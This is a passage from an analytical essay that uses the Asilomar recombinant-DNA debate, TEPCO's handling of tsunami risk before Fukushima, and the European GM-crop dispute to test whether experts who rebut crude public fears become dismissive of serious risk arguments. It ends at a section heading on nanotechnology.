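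In February 1975 about 150 biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work behind physical and biological barriers that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out the terms. Some experiments remained off limits, such as those with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The organizers also listed unknowns, including how well laboratory bacteria survive outside, whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them, and whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. They added that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected. Because they had acknowledged this uncertainty from the start, their later reversal is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if they had claimed to know the risks.

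### Frankenstein at City Hall

Newspapers paid little attention to recombinant DNA before Asilomar and then ran scare headlines, according to *Doomsday*, a 1977 Time cover story. Some of the imagery was older than the technique. The historical study *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 New York Times report that linked recombinant DNA to the science-fiction idea of creating "armies of obedient slaves".

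The best-known confrontation took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot, warned that the scientists might produce an incurable disease or "even a monster", as Gizmodo recounts. He called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, where he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning scientific abbreviations, according to the transcript of MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a documentary about the hearings.

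GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) quotes Vellucci telling the hearing that some people thought his references to Frankenstein were a big joke, and that they were his way of describing what happens when genes are combined in a new way. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* quotes a press release in which he wrote that a tiny microorganism could be as destructive as "a full scale monster". His underlying concern was roughly the one in the Berg letter, that an altered microbe might spread out of control.

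The Harvard scientists also heard that concern from people who understood the technique, including Jonathan King of MIT and Ruth Hubbard of Harvard, two scientific critics of the research who spoke at the hearing. The practitioners had written the serious argument themselves, and colleagues kept repeating it to them, so the first part of the carry-over hypothesis, that practitioners mostly meet caricatures, does not hold here.

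The council paused the research and appointed a panel of citizens to study it. The panel recommended letting the work continue under special rules, and the council agreed in February 1977 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed, and he voted for the ordinance.

The other popular image came from *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's 1969 novel about a lethal microbe from space. Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard Medical School, responded to it in a public lecture in January 1977. The student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, printed a condensed version as *Darwin, Pasteur, and the Andromeda Strain*. Davis distinguished three events that the public tended to treat as one: making a harmful organism, infecting a laboratory worker, and starting an epidemic. At Camp Detrick, where the US Army had worked for 25 years on the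 most infectious germs known, staff had suffered 423 laboratory infections, none of which had spread to anyone outside the laboratory. Davis also argued that gut bacteria have been exposed to DNA from dying animal cells for millions of years, so most combinations of bacterial and animal DNA must already have occurred in nature without producing a successful new germ.

Davis thought the risks much smaller than the public had been led to believe. Yet he conceded that a strain carrying the gene for botulinum toxin "would indeed present a real danger of laboratory infection". He also said that extensive investigation was needed into whether a weakened strain could pass its plasmid to a hardier one before dying out. At least in this lecture, he rebutted the Andromeda Strain and still stated the serious argument fairly.

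Congress worried biologists more than Vellucci did. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored legislation to create a national commission similar to those that regulated atomic energy. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that Kennedy put off action in September 1977 and that the legislation later failed in a House committee, partly because two chairmen disliked each other. Until then, researchers had good reason to think a law could restrict their work for years.

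### When Watson and Berg changed their minds

Watson looks at first like a clear case of carry-over. He signed the 1974 letter but later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". The remark appears in a 2025 article for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine. In 1977 Time described him as infuriated by "unreasoning opposition".

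But Watson had changed his mind before most of that opposition existed. On the second day of Asilomar, he called for ending the moratorium without the kind of restrictions one working group had just proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, immediately asked what had changed in the past six months. Two days later, and 16 months before the Cambridge hearings, Watson was among the four or five people who voted against the final statement.

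One change was that the participants had heard some evidence. The day before Watson spoke, the British bacteriologists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. That was relevant to the first kind of experiment in the Berg letter, but much less so to cancer viruses. Watson also had a practical reason to dislike the rules, since he directed Cold Spring Harbor, which studied tumour viruses. In a much later interview, he still brought up the four years that passed before biologists could use the technique on them. But he had not always been casual about safety. When a Yale biologist suggested at a 1973 meeting that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for progress against cancer, Watson objected that the victims could easily be people with no connection to the research.

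Berg is a better test of the hypothesis, because he defended the precautions at Asilomar and reversed himself only after the public controversy. By October 1977 he was arguing against one of the bills in Congress. He said specialists agreed almost unanimously that a bit of foreign DNA could not turn the weakened K-12 into a disease-causing organism, or even into one that could live in people. He also said that more than three years of experience had not borne out his fears. Berg had helped write the serious argument, and he now named the premise he no longer believed, as we would expect if he had rejected the argument on its merits.

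He also became bitter. By January 1979 Berg opposed any federal, state or local law on the research. He blamed sensationalist journalists, environmental groups and demagogic scientists and politicians for taking over what should have remained mainly a scientific issue. This resembles the contempt Scott Alexander feared, and Berg directed it at scientific critics as well as reporters. It could have made him harsher about any remaining doubts. But he had given specific reasons for his change of mind more than a year earlier, and his anger was mostly about committees, paperwork and delay. I would not infer from it that rebutting talk of monsters had changed his view of the hazard.

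In February 1978 the signatories of the Berg letter were considering a joint statement that their earlier fears had been exaggerated and that legislation was unnecessary. Daniel Nathans (1978), one of the eleven signatories, told Berg that he agreed with the proposed statement and that it was a good time to publish it, then described a new bill that two congressmen had drafted. He questioned a claim in the statement about how much the technique had taught biologists about disease and suggested leaving out a reference to public anxiety, but he did not object to what it said about risk. The signatories may have believed everything in the statement, but they were also writing to defeat a bill, and the timing makes these motives hard to separate.

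### What the new evidence covered

The most important new assessment came from a workshop that the NIH sponsored in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease considered whether recombinant DNA could turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. They reviewed feeding studies in which K-12 soon disappeared from the human gut, and attempts to make the strain virulent by giving it genes from bacteria that cause disease. Those attempts had largely failed because, as Davis had explained in his lecture, causing an epidemic depends on many genes working together. A bacterium has to infect people, reach the right part of the body, do damage there and pass to someone else, and one added fragment of DNA is very unlikely to supply all these abilities. The participants agreed that K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen in this way.

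Fredrickson notes that a working group at Asilomar had already considered how unlikely the conversion of K-12 was, but the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb this, and that "similar deductions" prevailed at Falmouth two years later. So the change in opinion came partly from molecular biologists finally listening to bacteriologists. Anderson, who had dealt with real epidemics of intestinal infections, had been unimpressed by the Berg letter since 1974. At Asilomar he asked for a show of hands from plasmid panel members who had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience.

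This counts against carry-over as the main explanation for the reassurance about K-12. Anderson reached his view before the scare headlines, and the Falmouth specialists knew more about gut infections than the biologists who had been answering Vellucci. If years of rebuttal made people dismissive, those who had done less of it should have been more worried. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, provides similar evidence. In 1974 he sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. He then spent much of his time building a weakened K-12 strain, and in spring 1977 he told the NIH that he no longer thought experiments with K-12 were dangerous in normal use.

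The hazard from viruses needed a different test. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, led experiments with polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice and is not known to infect people. Mice make antibodies to it, so a blood test can reveal an infection even when the animal looks healthy. The team spliced the complete polyoma DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into weakened K-12, and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection.

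When each plasmid carried one copy of the viral DNA, the bacteria infected no mice. This is partly because polyoma DNA is a ring, and splicing it into a plasmid means cutting the ring open, so a mouse cell that takes up the plasmid doesn't receive a working virus. Once the researchers cut the viral DNA back out, it could infect mice again. They also tested bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, carrying two copies of polyoma DNA joined end to end. The two copies contain one unbroken sequence that runs across the join, and a cell can recover a complete ring from it. Injecting these phages infected some mice, though far less efficiently than injecting polyoma virus itself.

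The results were reassuring about the most likely accident, in which a worker swallows bacteria that carry a viral gene. They also showed that cloned viral DNA could cause an infection under some conditions, and some critics thought the results pointed towards danger. The study covered only one virus in one animal, and both supporters and critics could use it to support their views. The results came out in 1979, so they cannot explain why Berg changed his mind in 1977, but they may have made it easier for him and others to keep their new view.

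### Wright's explanation

In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright attributes the reassurance to politics. She treats Falmouth as one of three meetings that defused the controversy, along with Bethesda in 1976 and Ascot, in England, in 1978. The scientists had first considered several organisms and several ways they could cause harm. Under the threat of legislation, they concentrated on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, a question that specialists could answer with a confident no. Drawing on an unpublished transcript of the Bethesda meeting, Wright reports that some participants wanted to focus on epidemics because the public feared them and a convincing answer would end much of the opposition.

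In July 1977, soon after Falmouth, The New York Times carried the message under the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare After All". But the Berg letter had raised the concern that K-12 might pass new DNA to other bacteria better able to survive. This could happen without K-12 itself becoming a dangerous germ, and the agreement at Falmouth on epidemics did not settle whether it would.

Wright's account differs from the carry-over hypothesis because the scientists she describes had not become worse at judging the serious argument. They could tell it apart from the crude one and chose to answer the crude one because that would calm the public, much like the "weak man" move described earlier. Her use of private transcripts matters because a reader who knew only the public statements could not tell which process had produced them.

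Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues more broadly that social interests settled the dispute, rather than the resolution of technical problems. Comparing Britain with the United States gives this some support. Britain's advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978, although scientists in both countries had much the same evidence. The two policies converged after 1978 as governments began to worry about falling behind in biotechnology. This is good evidence that interests shaped the rules, but weaker evidence of what individual biologists believed. Politics mattered most in deciding which questions got a thorough answer, and its influence doesn't make the Falmouth conclusion about K-12 wrong.

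Several of the concerns raised in 1974 and 1975 were still unanswered when the rules loosened. In September 1979 the NIH's advisory committee voted to exempt much of the work with E. coli K-12 from the NIH's guidelines. By then, Stuart Levy had found that disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than expected. His work on whether those strains passed on their genes had not covered the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. A month before the vote, an NIH meeting had recommended measuring survival and plasmid transfer in ordinary wild strains, but no one had yet done so. If even wild strains rarely passed on their plasmids, the weakened ones would be safer still. One member of the committee concluded that the hazards looked no smaller than when the NIH wrote its guidelines.

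Biologists could also infer little about other bacteria from the reassuring evidence on K-12. NIH (1977) correspondence from the month of the Falmouth workshop shows that Kennedy's staff saw a serious "loophole" in the guidelines after reading research that involved *Bacillus subtilis*. The Asilomar organizers had also warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture could cause serious problems, and experiments with a laboratory strain could not settle whether it would. The concern about agriculture returned in the dispute over genetically modified crops.

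Another concern was never considered as a scientific matter. At Asilomar, a group called Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the public should take part. Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, helped write it. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

### What the safety record can show

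No epidemic from recombinant DNA followed, and none of the accidents that the biologists feared in 1975 is known to have happened. This is strong evidence that the people who called the danger exaggerated were right about ordinary laboratory work, but they had much weaker evidence at the time. By early 1978 researchers could point to more than 250 investigations with no sign of harm. If each investigation had a 1.2% chance of causing visible harm, the probability of 250 safe ones in a row would be 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%. The record could therefore rule out frequent accidents, but not rare and terrible ones. Most of the work had also taken place under the precautions that biologists were trying to relax, so it was a poor guide to what would have happened without them.

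Fifty years of experience have removed much of the doubt about the hazard, but they don't show how anyone reached a judgment in 1975 or 1977. If Watson dismissed the danger because he resented the rules, and Curtiss did so after building and testing a strain, the later record supports both equally. Fredrickson argued that anyone assessing Asilomar should ignore both the accidents that never happened and the benefits that did. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters agreed that scientists had no firm basis for estimating the harm in 1973 or 1975. He thought the precautions had delayed research by two or three years at most. By Fredrickson's standard, Watson was more confident at Asilomar than the evidence justified, even though he turned out to be right, while Berg in 1977 had a good case about K-12 and a weaker one about everything else.

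The record also concerns accidents, and the Asilomar organizers left biological warfare off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), another anniversary piece, reports that the Soviet Union sent three respected scientists who hid their links to its weapons programme. Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to develop biological weapons in return for much more funding. Nobody at the conference seems to have realised why the three were there.

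## Nuclear power in Japan: reassurance that became a reason not to act

Berg and his colleagues raised an alarm and later took it back. Japan's nuclear power companies started with reassurance, which made it harder for them to act when their own calculations gave cause for alarm.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast. The three reactors that were running had shut down automatically when the ground shook, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown and needs constant cooling. The water knocked out most of the power for the cooling systems and instruments. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

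In 2008, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the station, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. TEPCO had still built nothing to protect the station from a wave of that size when a tsunami about that high struck in 2011. Benedict (2014) notes in *The myth of absolute safety* that an independent Japanese commission and the official investigation both blamed the accident on human failings rather than on the earthquake or the tsunami.

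### A promise of absolute safety

The Japanese phrase *anzen shinwa* ("safety myth") refers to the public assurance that a severe accident, one that badly damages a reactor's core, could not happen in Japan. Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in the foreword to its report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that people in Japan widely assumed such an accident was "simply unthinkable". Plant operators accepted this assumption, and neither regulators nor the government challenged it.

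TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) describes how the company helped create the myth. Its public communication policy started from the premise that nuclear power is dangerous and that safety measures have to control the danger. But TEPCO did not volunteer any specific risks, so the public heard only that the company had taken a series of measures and the plants were therefore safe. In 2001 the power companies ran a campaign to bring a million people to nuclear plants, and many TEPCO employees from other departments helped with the visits. After the accident, some of them said they regretted telling people the plants were absolutely safe.

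Many of the people who gave the assurance were therefore not the ones who assessed tsunamis. The carry-over hypothesis is about how rebutting a claim affects the person who rebuts it, but at TEPCO any effect on the engineers' judgment would often have had to pass from one department to another.

The public's fear was also not much of a caricature. People near a nuclear plant worried that a reactor might release radiation, and a careful argument about tsunamis reaches the same conclusion. The usual reply to Skynet does not address Russell's argument, but an employee who says that a severe accident cannot happen rejects the conclusion of every serious argument that one could, including any made in the future.

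### How the promise blocked safeguards

Suppose an operator has promised that its plant is safe, and an engineer then proposes a backup pump for an accident the promise ruled out. If the operator installs the pump, neighbours may ask why a safe plant needs it. Opponents may ask the same in court, and the regulator may ask whether the plant should run before the pump is ready. The operator can avoid these questions by delaying the pump. TEPCO's post-accident documents contain evidence for each part of this reasoning.

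In October 2012 a reform task force led by TEPCO's president examined why the company had added no new measures against severe accidents since 2002. TEPCO (2012) cited concern that new measures would make nearby communities think something was wrong with the existing plants and would add momentum to anti-nuclear movements. It also cited a "latent fear" that the plants would have to stay shut until the measures were in place. *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues before tsunami* (2012), in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that this statement was TEPCO's first acknowledgement that it could have avoided the Fukushima crisis.

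The worry about courts came from a lawsuit in which opponents tried to cancel the permit of another company's nuclear plant, Ikata. When the government considered making measures against severe accidents compulsory, the power companies' federation strongly opposed this, partly because of what had come up in that lawsuit. TEPCO explains that a company that acknowledged needing such measures would find it very difficult to argue that its current plants were safe enough.

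The same concern influenced how TEPCO learned from accidents abroad. In December 1999, a flood got past the protective walls of the Le Blayais plant in France and caused a loss of power. TEPCO studied why the walls had failed, and the industry confirmed that Japanese designs allowed for the worst conceivable tsunamis and tides. But TEPCO paid no attention to how easily the flood had cut the power, or to what the French did afterward. In a later analysis, TEPCO listed among its reasons the expense, the extra work, and the fear that if it admitted such an accident was possible, it might lose its permit or face a long shutdown.

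The IAEA also found that in some cases regulators left rules unchanged or did without complex emergency drills because they worried the public might conclude the plants were unsafe. The drills are a clear example of reassurance reducing safety, because a drill costs little and the objection was to how it would look.

A promise of complete safety also changed which safeguards seemed worth proposing. TEPCO's staff assumed that local communities and the authorities would accept only a defence that stopped a tsunami entirely. Portable pumps and spare power supplies limit the damage after water has come in, so proposing them would have meant telling people that it might. The staff therefore thought about sea walls and hardly considered pumps or spare power.

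After the accident, TEPCO adopted the message that nuclear power is never absolutely safe. An operator that says this openly can add a safeguard without contradicting itself, so the change should make improvements easier if the old promise was a large part of the problem. It is less clear whether the change has worked. In *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, Suzuki (2026) lists whether safety regulation has overcome the myth among the main questions for a review of the decade after the accident.

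### The estimate of 15.7 metres

The designers of Fukushima Daiichi planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for assessing tsunamis. TEPCO used it to raise its figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, then lifted some pumps and made buildings more watertight. But the method relied on historical records, so it left out the possibility of a large tsunami starting in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, where none had been recorded.

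In July 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, concluded that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the trench, including the part off Fukushima. TEPCO realised that this would raise its figures but waited six years to calculate by how much. It left the matter to the civil engineers' society, which was developing a way to estimate tsunami probabilities, partly by polling experts.

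In 2006 a trainee at TEPCO's headquarters worked out how a flood above the assumed height would affect one of the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and what countermeasures it would require. TEPCO wrote in 2013 that some of the trainee's measures still looked useful. Nobody had evaluated them seriously at the time because the company thought the 2002 method was cautious enough.

TEPCO finally calculated the tsunami height between March and July 2008, while rechecking its plants against new earthquake guidelines. It took a model of the source of the 1896 Meiji Sanriku tsunami, which had struck further north, and applied it off Fukushima, as the government body's conclusion implied it should. The highest water level it calculated for the station was 15.7 metres, enough to flood the main buildings.

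In June and July TEPCO estimated that a sea wall would cost several tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars. It also concluded that it could not verify whether its in-house tsunami calculation was reliable. Managers thought the calculation was a weak basis for countermeasures, and that the public would more readily accept figures from an academic society. In June 2009 TEPCO asked the civil engineers' society to review the model. In August 2010 the employee coordinating the issue worried that waiting for the answer would cause more delay, and TEPCO formed a working group to study countermeasures. The society had not finished its review when the tsunami struck.

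In 2009 TEPCO used newer data on tides and the sea floor to raise its official figure to 6.1 metres, and it lifted the motors of some cooling pumps. But the IAEA found that TEPCO took no interim measures in response to the much higher estimate, and that the regulator did not require it to act promptly. TEPCO later thought that waterproof battery rooms or backup power might have prevented the worst of the radioactive release.

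The company also kept the estimate from the public, even though withholding information about an earlier risk had recently backfired. In 2003 it told the regulator that seven faults under the sea near its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa station might be active, but it did not tell local residents, because it had concluded that the faults posed no safety problem. One of those faults caused a large earthquake in 2007, and residents were furious to learn what TEPCO had known. TEPCO then strengthened the role of a coordinator who was supposed to represent the community's point of view. That coordinator attended the discussion of the 15.7-metre figure in June 2008, but TEPCO still did not make the figure public.

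Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have acted on the estimate. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit, but the Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives charged with criminal negligence, finding that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. In June 2022 it had ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees, because a sea wall designed around the estimate would probably not have prevented the flooding. Executives who were not legally liable may still have judged the danger badly.

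### Cost, weak regulation and doubt about the seismology

TEPCO had ordinary reasons to delay. A sea wall was expensive, and scandals and the 2007 earthquake had already reduced how much of the time its reactors ran. But the company was willing to spend a similar amount to deal with cracks in a reactor's shroud, a steel cylinder around the core, because a crack could force a long shutdown, even though by its own account this spending did nothing for safety. TEPCO did not make the battery rooms watertight, which would surely have cost much less than a sea wall, because that would not directly have kept a reactor running. So cost explains the missing sea wall better than it explains the failure to take cheaper precautions.

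The Japanese parliament's investigation commission, NAIIC, mainly attributed the disaster to weak regulation in its 2012 report. It found "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The safety regulator at the time was part of the ministry that also promoted nuclear energy, and the law limited when and how it could carry out inspections. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, later wrote with a co-author that the disaster was a failure of governance rather than of engineering.

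Regulatory capture explains why nobody made TEPCO act, but not why TEPCO did so little on its own. Capture and the safety myth are also partly connected. IAEA experts who reviewed Japan's regulators in 2007 found that no law covered accidents worse than the plants were designed for, because "Japanese plants are considered to be adequately safe". They also judged that the regulator's decisions were effectively independent of the agency that promoted nuclear power. If they were right, shared confidence in the plants may have weakened regulation as much as industry influence did.

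The best defence of TEPCO's managers is that the seismology was uncertain. The government body and the civil engineers' society disagreed about whether a large tsunami could start off Fukushima, and there was no record of one. Earthquakes of magnitude 9 had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, but Japanese seismologists had not agreed that one was possible near Japan. The regulator also thought the 2008 result called for further study. So even a manager with no public promise to protect could reasonably have asked for a second opinion.

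However, the missing record was weak evidence of safety. Research on tsunamis along that coast covered about 400 years. If a huge tsunami has the same small probability *p* of striking each year, the probability that 400 years contain none is

P(none in 400 years) = (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰

If a tsunami strikes once in 1,000 years on average, the probability of a clean record is about 67%, so one would expect a clean record. The probability falls to 5% only if such tsunamis strike about once in 134 years. By contrast, designers of nuclear plants could generally ignore an event only if they expected it less than once in a million years. TEPCO's tsunami specialists thought the caution built into their method covered the rarer waves, but the method assumed there was no tsunami source off Fukushima.

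The uncertainty also mattered more because a flood would be what TEPCO called a "cliff-edge" event. A wave slightly below the level of the site might do limited harm, while one slightly above it could disable all the cooling at once. The tsunami specialists did not know this because the company had not trained them in reactor accidents, and the engineers who designed the equipment took the specialists' figure as given. This can explain part of the delay without assuming bad faith or any effect of public reassurance. Still, doubt about the estimate justified having it reviewed but not leaving the batteries unprotected in the meantime.

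### What officials believed and what they could admit

A manager who privately expects a large tsunami might say nothing because of a lawsuit. That manager is constrained by a public commitment but has not misjudged the danger. The case would support the carry-over hypothesis only if reassuring people had changed what managers privately believed.

There is good evidence that many officials sincerely believed their plants were safe. A government-appointed panel concluded in July 2012 that the power companies and the government were "bound by a myth of nuclear safety" and so failed to see the danger as real, according to Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*. The IAEA called the confidence in Japan's plants a "basic assumption", its term for a belief so taken for granted that people hold it without noticing. It distinguishes basic assumptions from espoused values, the goals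 and principles that people can state when asked. TEPCO wrote that all its former nuclear executives considered safety the top priority. They could have believed this and still done very little if they assumed that the plants were already safe.

Other people at TEPCO seem to have judged the danger better. The staff responsible for reactor safety expected an external event, such as an earthquake or a flood, to have worse effects than a failure inside the plant, but the company took no notable measures against external events for ten years. The employee who coordinated the tsunami work thought the company was waiting too long. Even the managers who asked what a sea wall would cost had not simply dismissed the tsunami estimate. These people could still follow a serious argument, but the company did not act on what they knew.

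A document from November 2010 is harder to interpret. TEPCO's nuclear risk committee was preparing a scenario about accidents worse than the plants were designed to withstand. The scenario described the risk that the authorities might start to regulate such accidents, which could require costly equipment and changes to existing reactors, and could revive a lawsuit over a permit. It did not describe the accident itself. In February 2011, a month before the tsunami, the company-wide risk committee accepted the scenario without discussing whether TEPCO was prepared for a nuclear disaster.

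The document was internal, so it suggests that concern about opponents had changed how managers thought in private. This resembles seepage, in which experts absorb outside critics' framing into their own thinking. But internal papers can come out in court, and a cautious manager who believed a reactor could melt down might avoid writing it down. So the document is good evidence of TEPCO's priorities but weaker evidence of its managers' beliefs.

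TEPCO's account of its own motives also deserves some suspicion. Critics had called its earlier report on the accident self-justifying. A company facing enormous claims would rather seem overconfident than dishonest, so it served TEPCO's interests to say that managers sincerely thought the plants were safe. Its admission that it had avoided safety measures for fear of lawsuits is more credible because it did not serve the company's interests.

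Where TEPCO's managers sincerely believed that their plants were safe, reassuring the public may not have been the cause. They had finished a programme of severe accident measures in 2002, and their reviews found that the risk of core damage compared well with that of reactors abroad. TEPCO comes closest to the carry-over hypothesis in a diagram of causes, where a "desire to believe that safety was adequate" appears near the need to explain oneself after admitting that a plant was unsafe. A promise could plausibly change a belief in this way, but the company offers this as an interpretation, without evidence that it happened to any particular manager.

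A useful comparison is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted in March 1979 after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. President Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that years of operation without harm to the public had turned a belief that nuclear plants were safe into a conviction. It also criticised a persistent assumption that engineers could make plants "people-proof", which had led regulators to neglect operator training. Regulators had licensed the reactor 13 months before the accident, with several safety questions still open.

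The commission attributed this overconfidence to a good record and trust in equipment, and TEPCO had both. American companies had also reassured the public, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reassurance. But the comparison does make it more likely that TEPCO's managers would have been overconfident even if the company had never reassured the public. The reassurances had a clearer effect on colleagues who did have doubts, because any safeguard they proposed could be taken as evidence that the company had misled the public.

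## Nanotechnology: grey goo and the lesson drawn from modified crops

TEPCO put off safeguards partly because of how its managers expected the public to react. In the early 2000s, many scientists in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, also worried a great deal about public reaction. They based their expectations largely on the European dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops. Social scientists studied the public as well as the experts in both cases, so it is possible to check whether practitioners mostly faced naive fears or only believed they did.

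### What GM scientists believed about the public

Until 1996, European regulators and biotechnology companies expected genetically modified (GM) food to reach the market without much trouble. Controversy began when the first cargoes of GM soya and maize arrived from the United States. From April 1998 the European Union approved no new GM products, and large food retailers promised to keep GM ingredients out of their own-brand products.

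Many scientists blamed the opposition on ignorance, an explanation social scientists call the deficit model. It holds that people worry about a technology mainly because they lack knowledge, so those who learn the science should come to support it. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, quote the slogan "To know science is to love it". A scientist who accepts the model can answer any objection from outside the field by saying that the objector doesn't understand the technology.

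For *'The scientists think and the public feels'* (2004), Cook, Pieri and Robbins drew on 50 hours of interviews with GM scientists, non-specialists and other people involved in the debate. They found that the scientists talked about non-experts in ways that undermined their role in the debate, casting doubt on their rationality, knowledge and objectivity. The scientists also tended to speak of "the public" as a uniform body that did not include them. One of the scientists, quoted in Cook's *The language of the GM technology debate*, compared activists who tore up GM plants to the book burners of the 1940s.

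Cook's team also found that supporters of GM food used the phrase "Frankenstein foods" far more often than opponents did, and used it to complain about those opponents. If that is right, GM scientists may have heard the caricature mostly from colleagues and allies, and could easily have overestimated how many people believed it.

This finding deserves some caution because Cook openly opposes GM crops and described it in a polemical article for The Ecologist. The interviews also came from a small group. Robbins and Cook (2005), in *Presentation of Genetically Modified (GM) Crop Research to Non-specialists, 1997-2002*, list 17 GM scientists, all at the University of Reading. How scientists talk about the public also doesn't show how they would judge a careful paper about, say, the spread of modified genes to wild plants.

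Simis and colleagues found more variety when they asked scientists at a large American university what came to mind when they heard "the public". About three quarters of the comments described the public as other people. Only 18% were negative, including one that "most people are idiots", while 15% praised the public's interest or its contribution to science. In another 12%, scientists counted themselves as part of the public, and 13% objected to the term. Some comments therefore expressed the contempt that Scott Alexander feared, but most did not.

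### What the public asked

*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports the most thorough check on scientists' beliefs, a project funded by the European Commission and known as PABE. In each of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, the researchers interviewed at least 20 people with a role in the GM dispute, including scientists, officials, company staff and campaigners. Between September 1998 and October 1999, they also held two-hour discussions with 55 groups of ordinary citizens across the five countries. In the first round, each group discussed food and farming in general for about half an hour before the researcher mentioned GM crops, so that people could draw on whatever they already thought relevant.

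The researchers identified ten "myths" about the public that were common among people involved in the dispute. Three of these were that people opposed GM food because they knew no genetics, that they demanded "zero risk", and that sensational journalism controlled their opinions. Those who blamed ignorance often cited a true-or-false item from a European survey: "Ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do". The researchers frequently heard that 70% of the population believed this. In the 1999 survey, 35% believed it, 35% gave the correct answer, and 30% said they didn't know. Even if everyone who said they didn't know had believed it, the total would have been 65%.

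The citizens in the discussion groups knew little about genetics, and said so, but their main questions did not require that knowledge. They asked who would benefit from GM crops, whether regulators were strong enough to control large companies, and who would be responsible if something unforeseen went wrong. They expected farmers and companies to break some of the rules, because people generally do. Some pointed out that bees fly from field to field, which is the beginning of a serious argument about modified pollen. They did not demand zero risk, and they assumed that nobody could predict every effect of a new technology. Official denials of that uncertainty made them suspicious.

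Some people inside the regulatory system had similar concerns. For *Governing at the Nanoscale*, Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006) interviewed the former chair of the British committee that assessed releases of GM organisms. He acknowledged that judging one crop at a time made it difficult to address the combined effects of many GM crops. The committee had left out this wider question because of how officials had defined its job, which could happen without anyone misjudging the argument.

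Marris and colleagues traced the experts' picture of the public to three sources: opinion surveys with closed questions, media coverage, and the activists they met in negotiations. Activists tend to take extreme positions when they negotiate, and journalists report those positions. The experts also filtered what they heard. At meetings organised by scientists, officials or companies, audience members who raised wider political questions were almost always told that this was not the right place. The experts did hear crude objections, but like the participants in Enke's experiments, they seem to have treated a filtered sample as complete.

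The PABE study has weaknesses. It relied heavily on conversations and observation, and does not report how many scientists held each of the ten beliefs. Brian Wynne, one of its main authors, was already a well-known critic of the deficit model. A two-hour discussion probably also brings out better questions than a phone-in programme does, so a scientist who mostly dealt with the press could truthfully have reported hearing worse ones.

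There is also some support for the deficit model. Lab Manager's *Understanding the Science Behind Genetically Modified Foods* reports a five-week study in which 231 American undergraduates learned the science behind GM food, came to see it as less risky and became more willing to eat it. In a survey covered in Food Safety News' *Researchers find extremists who know the least drive public opinion on GMOs* (2019), the strongest opponents knew the least science and overestimated what they knew. Learning genetics can correct a mistaken fear about genes in tomatoes, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a regulator is competent. A scientist who has often seen explanations dispel the first kind of worry might come to expect them to dispel the second.

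### The fear of becoming "the next GM"

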